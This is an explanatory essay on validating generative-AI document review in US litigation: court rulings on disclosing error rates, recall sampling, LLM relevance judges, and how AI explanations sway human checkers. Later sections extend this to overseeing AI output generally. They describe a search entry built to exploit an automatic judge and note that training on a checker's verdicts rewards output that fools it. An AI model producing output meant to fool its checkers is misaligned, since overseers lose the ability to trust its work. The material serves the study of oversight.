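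### Who gets to see the error rates

*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (New York Law Journal, 2026) identifies two principles in *Schulte* that producing parties rely on. The producing party chooses its own search method, as in *Hyles*, and an opponent needs evidence of a specific failure before it can examine the process. Without that evidence requirement, the parties could spend months arguing about the search instead of the lawsuit.

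Requesting parties answer that they can't show a failure without the figures that would reveal it. ComplexDiscovery acknowledges that calculating elusion requires documents that the producing party holds. It suggests that requesting parties compare what they receive with other sources and look for missing custodians or email threads.

Suppose the plaintiffs obtain 20 responsive LinkedIn emails from other companies, and only eight of them are in LinkedIn's production. If those 20 were a random sample, the estimated recall would be 40%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 64%. A judge might well accept that as a specific deficiency. But this check works only for emails that left the company, and internal messages are often the most important.

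The party running the review can also gain from what it misses, even if it hides nothing, since a damaging email that never turns up can't hurt its case. For example, it could leave out aiR's borderline documents and defend the choice by pointing to the higher precision, but its opponent would never learn how many responsive documents were left out. The lawyer's Rule 26(g) certificate discourages carelessness but contains no figures for the opponent to check.

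Two days after Beeler signed her order, Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge in the same district, was more receptive to a requesting party. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) describes his July 2 ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*. Uber was using conventional TAR, trained on its reviewers' labels. It had handed over about 18,000 documents and said its production was 25% complete. The FTC calculated a total of about 72,000 and called this "shockingly low". Uber expected about 156,000, because its 25% estimate had left out messages from Slack, a workplace chat service.

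The two sides also disagreed about why only 10% of the documents were responsive. Uber said its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were reading the requests too narrowly. "There is no real way to answer that question without data," Hixson wrote. He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the initial seed set.

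Uber argued that its training documents were work product because they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson replied that the same argument would protect the responsive documents too, so no review would ever lead to a production. He denied the FTC's other request, to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production was due in 11 days.

If Uber's reviewers had wrongly rejected 10% of those seed documents, the sample would contain about 30 mistakes, enough to show a pattern. If the sample contained no mistakes, the Rule of Three would put the error rate in that set at no more than about 1%. Neither result would measure the recall of the finished review, but the FTC could see how Uber was interpreting the FTC's requests. A language-model review has no training labels to sample, so a similar order would have to cover documents the model rejected.

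The strength of the evidence alone doesn't easily explain why Hixson's ruling and *Schulte* differ, because the FTC also started from a suspiciously low number. Berman and colleagues emphasise that Beeler was applying a protocol the parties had already agreed, and they expect courts to differ where no such protocol exists. Some courts have required validation of TAR, as in *Insulin Pricing*, so calling aiR a form of TAR doesn't settle the matter in favour of secrecy.

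Other parties have agreed to far more disclosure. On July 7, 2026, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered a protocol that the two sides had negotiated in *James v. Cerebras*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses AI to decide responsiveness must disclose:

- the model, its version and where it runs
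- any filtering before the AI review, and any types of document the AI can't process
- every prompt, with later changes marked and sent within three business days
- the validation method and the number of documents in the sample.

Minerva26 adds that a party must disclose any plan to combine two filters, and that its opponent may sample the documents the filters exclude. This sampling covers the documents the *Schulte* plaintiffs were worried about.

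The protocol's accuracy target is much weaker than its disclosure rules. The parties expect elusion of no more than 3%. Suppose a model reviews 200,000 documents and selects 2,000, of which 1,500 are responsive. At 3% elusion, 5,940 of the 198,000 documents it didn't select are also responsive, so its recall is only about 20%.

Minerva26 sees *Schulte* and *Cerebras* as opposite answers to whether language-model review is just another kind of TAR. But Illman was approving an agreement, and nobody had asked him to impose its terms on an unwilling party. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties that want error rates to write the requirement into their protocol before discovery begins. This is sound advice for two companies that each hold many documents and can offer each other the same terms, but an individual suing a large company has much less to offer in return.

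Requesting parties have a stronger case for seeing validation figures than for seeing prompts. A prompt may reveal how lawyers understand the case, but reading it doesn't show how well it works. An error rate reveals little about strategy and takes almost no effort to share once a party has calculated it. LinkedIn was already checking samples from every aiR category. If those samples were random, it could have estimated the model's recall on the 204,444 documents with little extra work. It would have needed another sample to find out what the search strings had removed.

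### Proposals to change the rules

Rule changes are unlikely to settle this argument soon. In August 2026, the Judicial Conference of the United States, the federal courts' policy-making body, requested comments by February 15, 2027 on its *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments* (2026). The draft would amend only four civil rules (5, 5.2, 6 and 55). It would not change Rule 26, on the scope of discovery, or Rule 34, on document requests.

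Rule-makers have paid more attention to AI-generated evidence at trial. The law firm Baker Botts reports that in May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to advance two draft rules on evidence derived from AI. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether draft Rules 707 and 901(c) are needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. In the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, Judge William Matthewman proposes notice requirements, pretrial challenges and jury instructions for fabricated recordings and other AI evidence. These proposals concern what a judge or jury may rely on, not how a party searches its files.

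In the same issue, Judge Xavier Rodriguez proposes a change that would affect discovery before software review begins. Rule 34 covers documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and courts disagree about whether that includes work messages on employees' own phones. Rodriguez would have courts presume that a company controls such messages on the phones of its officers, directors, supervisors and managers. Opponents would have to subpoena other employees individually.

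His proposal doesn't address AI review, but it would affect how many responsive documents reach it. In *Schulte*, Beeler also refused to order a search of the 19 custodians' text messages, which the protocol excluded unless the plaintiffs showed good cause. If any of those messages were responsive, neither the search strings nor aiR could have found them.

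## Supervising AI judgments that people cannot read in full

Lawyers and people in other fields must now answer for machine judgments that they can't read in full. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

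They also write that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Lawyers have worked on a closely related problem for about twenty years, but AI-oversight researchers seem to have made little use of the results. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) does build on e-discovery research, but it studies programs that filter data for later use. Research from outside litigation can help show which findings about document review also hold for other AI systems.

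### Learning from imperfect teachers

In the Redgrave data, S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more than its trainers did. AI developers hope for the same effect on a larger scale, because people may have to train systems that are more capable than they are. In 2023, Burns and colleagues simulated this situation by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. Li and Cai (2026) summarise the finding in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, writing that the strong model can predict better than the weaker model that supplied its labels.

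A teacher's random mistakes do less harm than shared ones, as with first-pass reviewers. Suppose 1,000 responsive documents share a code name, and reviewers miss 300 of them. If they miss them at random, a classifier trained on their decisions can still rank all 1,000 near the top. If the 300 are all spreadsheets, because the reviewers thought the request covered only messages, the classifier learns to reject spreadsheets too. The reviewers' recall is 70% in both cases, but the classifier's could be close to 100% in the first and 70% in the second.

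Li and Cai prove a general version of this for linear programs. They divide a teacher's error into a part that the student can reproduce and a part that it can't. For the simplest kind of student,

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can reproduce.

In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but their students' errors are 3 and 6.

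Comparing teachers with one another doesn't reveal the errors they share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which a pair of teachers give identical labels but the truth differs. A student trained by the first teacher does worse than that teacher in one situation (a squared error of 4.25 against 3.25) and better in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Unlabelled data can't show which situation applies, so someone has to supply correct labels. The number needed depends on how much the teachers' labels leave undetermined, not on how complex the student is.

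Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a small neural network that learns from a simpler one in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. With plenty of data, the network corrects errors in the simpler one's labels early in training, but further training can make it worse again. This finding supports the legal practice of having an expert label a sample, though the proofs don't cover the retraining of large neural networks.

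According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct labels. Confidently wrong labels can be especially harmful when the new data differ from the training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that, in practice, the teacher and the data are often both systematically biased. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about. That may not remove a bias the student has learned so well that it is confident in its biased answers.

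### Machines that check machines

A language model could supply the correct labels far more cheaply than an expert if its labels were good enough. Researchers in information retrieval have argued about this since at least 2023, when *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* described several ways to divide the work between people and models.

At TREC 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human relevance judgments with those of UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model. Rankings of 75 sets of search results were much the same whichever judgments were used (Kendall's tau of 0.89), and the researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human judges. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagree in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Among the top 20 sets, tau was only 0.51, which means that the two rankings put roughly a quarter of pairs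 in opposite order.

Clarke's team had also entered results designed to score well with an automatic judge. They pooled the top documents from 15 searches, then used GPT-4o to grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. The entry ranked 5th when graded by UMBRELA and 28th when graded by the human judges.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA to re-rank its results. The results improved according to human judgments, but UMBRELA could no longer measure how good they were. It scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the same systems scored 0.68 to 0.72 on human judgments. Among the top five systems, the two kinds of judgment disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs.

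The rankings are weaker evidence than the scores. People judged only 27 of the 301 queries, and a second group of human judges might also have ranked the top 20 systems differently. The gap between 0.95 and 0.72 is much harder to explain by chance.

Lawyers need absolute figures such as recall, and language models' judgments seem less reliable for those than for ranking search systems. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four auditors from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts and three language models grade the same 812 pairs of queries and legal documents. The models' agreement with the auditors was fair to moderate (kappa 0.32 to 0.53), and they tended to give higher grades. On measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top, the models' grades often ranked 15 search systems much as the auditors' grades did, sometimes more closely than a single auditor's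 grades. The models' grades were less reliable for measuring precision and recall, and Fernandes and colleagues advise against using them for that purpose.

A model can also give the right label for the wrong reason. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested this on Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted every relevant passage for 120 queries. On the 2009 set of queries, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 90% of the relevant articles but rejected only 30% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 57% of the relevant articles but rejected 81% of those irrelevant ones.

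Saha and colleagues then asked models to extract the relevant passages from articles that people had marked relevant. In GPT-4.1-mini's most precise run on the 2009 set, people had highlighted 62% of the text it extracted, and it found 72% of the text they had highlighted. Models did worse when the relevant text was scattered or was a short passage in a long article. These are small, older models, so current ones may do much better. People would also disagree about where a relevant passage begins and ends. But a test that compares only yes-or-no labels can't detect when a model picks out the wrong passages.

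Using several machine judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested configurations of one model against human labels and cautions that agreement among the configurations isn't independent evidence. Suppose a model finds 700 of 1,000 responsive documents, and a related model checks the documents it rejected. If both misread the request in the same way, the second model might find only 50 of the 300 missed documents. Estimated recall would then be 700/750, or 93%, when the true figure is 70%.

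### Showing the checker the machine's reasons

The Redgrave expert changed ten labels after reading aiR's reasons, and nobody could tell whether he had corrected mistakes or had merely been persuaded. Researchers can tell the difference in controlled studies because they know the right answers.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science articles. On average, 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most closely matching paragraphs, and a third saw an AI explanation of the answer.

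| Shown to the checker | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. If the explanation group accepted a share *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, then

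0.7*a* + 0.3*b* = 0.865 and 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*) = 0.808.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6*b* − 0.3 = 0.057, so *b* is about 0.60.

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, but the explanation group was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. It made up for much of this by accepting nearly all the right ones. An overseer who measured only overall accuracy could therefore miss that the checkers were accepting most of the wrong answers.

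The design probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones, whereas aiR gives reasons for and against. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result.

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI system was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI system 60.5%. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI system's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

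The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI system's work on those 280 sentences. Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy. They raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the system was right and did no measurable harm when the system was wrong. Adding the system's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the system was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. With quoted evidence and majority voting, the combined method reached 91.3% accuracy.

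In a later round, after the participants had had more practice, the quoted evidence no longer helped. Showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

Other studies report mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI suggestions raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on difficult questions that the AI had answered correctly, but didn't significantly change accuracy where the AI was wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), adding quoted evidence and an explanation of how it supported the AI's verdict didn't make people rely more on wrong advice. The paper warns that selective quotation could still mislead them.

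*READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Much of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so the exact effects may not carry over to lawyers or engineers. But a reviewer who has already seen the AI's judgment is a poor source of independent labels. In an earlier Brazilian project that Fernandes and colleagues describe, an expert reviewed a language model's relevance scores and agreed with all of them, and the project's researchers suspected confirmation bias.

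An overseer can avoid much of this problem by having the checker record a judgment first, as in the blind samples that courts have ordered. The checker can then look at the quoted passages, and finally at the machine's reasoning.

### How many failures a clean sample can hide

Random sampling transfers most directly to AI judgments, because the arithmetic is the same for emails and any other set of finished outputs. If a checker reads 3,000 random items from four million and finds no failures, the Rule of Three (3 divided by the sample size) gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. The whole set could still contain up to about 4,000 failures.

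Lowering that limit takes a lot of reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels on the items a filter selected can't limit how many relevant items it missed. Someone has to sample what the filter left out, which in a document review includes whatever reviewers rejected. They also prove that, when there are no misses to find, no method can do much better than simple random sampling. The reading required is proportional to the number of excluded items divided by the number of misses the checker wants to rule out.

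This table applies the same arithmetic to a set of four million items, assuming that the checker finds no failures:

| To be 95% confident of fewer than | Items to read | Hours at 50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 failures | 3,000 | 60 |
| 400 failures | 30,000 | 600 |
| 40 failures | 290,000 | 5,800 |
| 4 failures | 2,100,000 | 42,000 |

These figures hold only if the checker recognises every failure. The Redgrave reviewers recognised about two-thirds of the responsive documents they read. At that rate, if a checker found no failures in a sample of 3,000, there could still be as many as about 6,000 failures, instead of 4,000.

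A party can usually tolerate missing a few thousand ordinary responsive documents, but missing even a few privileged ones can be serious. Some failures of AI systems are also serious even when they are rare. Sampling can show that such failures are uncommon, but showing that they never happen would take an impractically large sample.

Bodkin and colleagues run into the same limit with their proposal, in which independent auditors ask developers to explain selected pieces of AI-assisted work. If developers would fail on a quarter of the pieces, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits at a failure rate of 5%, and the same calculation gives about 4,600 at 0.1%. Each audit includes a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, so nobody could hold 4,600 of them. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest relying more on warning signs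 when failures are rare.

Warning signs can help an overseer find many more failures. Suppose 4,000 of the four million items are failures, and a risk score places 90% of them among the 40,000 highest-scoring items. A sample of 3,000 from that group would contain about 270 failures, compared with three in a random sample of the same size from all the items. But finding no failures in the high-risk sample gives no information about failures that the score can't detect, so an overseer needs the random sample as well.

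### Where the comparison with documents breaks down

Unlike an email written years before a lawsuit, an AI system can change in response to being checked. If its developers train it on the checker's verdicts, they reward output that fools the checker as well as output that is good. The Waterloo team's TREC entry shows how easily a search system can exploit a known judge. A random sample of existing outputs still gives a valid estimate for those outputs, as long as the checker can recognise the failures, but it doesn't justify the same confidence in the system after developers retrain it or give it new tasks.

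Recall and precision also depend on yes-or-no labels. Cameron points out that the Redgrave study tested only such labels, while lawyers also use generative AI to write summaries and chronologies. A chronology has no agreed list of facts from which to calculate recall. Cameron also cites Maura Grossman's point that a citation shows the tool looked at the right document, not that it interpreted the document correctly. In Irons and colleagues' study, the kind of help people received did not significantly affect their accuracy on short facts such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people who saw AI explanations were less accurate than those who read the full article.

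Finally, a reviewer can usually judge one document, or one email with its attachments, without knowing how the software labelled the others. Reviewers usually can't judge an AI agent's decisions separately like this, because the agent works in many steps and uses the result of each step in the next. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) describes how a single wrong label early in an agent's work could affect hundreds of later decisions.

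If one early mistake can spoil a whole run, each run counts as one item in a sample, however many steps it contains. Suppose an overseer reads 3,000 steps without finding a failure, but they come from only 30 runs of 100 steps each. The overseer has checked 30 items, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 10% of runs. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would mean checking 3,000 complete runs, or 300,000 steps.
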